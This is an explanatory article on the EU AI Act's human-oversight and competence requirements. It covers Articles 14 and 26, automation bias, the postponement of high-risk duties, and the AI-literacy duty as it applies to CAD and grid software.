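The AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, requires some overseers to be competent, but as of December 2026 this requirement does not yet apply. Most of the Act's duties concern "high-risk" systems. Under *Article 26*, as reproduced by the European Commission, organisations that use such a system must assign its oversight to people with "the necessary competence, training and authority" and must support them.

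The European Commission's *Article 14* covers the system's design. Its makers must enable overseers to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it malfunctions, remain aware of automation bias, interpret its output, override or reverse that output, and stop the system safely. Neither article sets a minimum detection rate or requires unaided tests or practice. *Article 14* requires two competent people to confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it, but only for certain systems that identify people from biometric data, with exceptions for areas such as law enforcement.

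Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to prevent it. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on AI providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. For example, a reviewer who knows about the bias may still not have time to read the changes they must approve if the number of changes doubles.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses that the Act lists, such as some in employment and critical infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI that is high-risk because of its role in certain regulated products. Systems already on the market by then generally come under the rules only if their design later changes significantly. The EU postponed the duties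 partly because the technical standards were not ready. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists one standard, on quality management, as published and the rest as still in development.

An ordinary CAD assistant will probably not count as high-risk even then. It helps design a product but is not a safety component of it, and the amended law excludes AI used solely for user assistance, automation or convenience where safety is not involved. An agent that operates software for an electricity grid might count if its failure could endanger people. The amendment took AI in machinery out of the full high-risk rules and left its requirements to further legislation, according to *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case.

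A broader duty already applies to companies that use AI at work, including in CAD. Until July 2026, they had to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to take measures to help staff develop it, and the European Union states that they need not guarantee any particular level. AI literacy also differs from skill in the underlying work. A company could probably meet this duty with a course on how AI models make mistakes, without checking whether its designers can still tell what a hole's position depends on.
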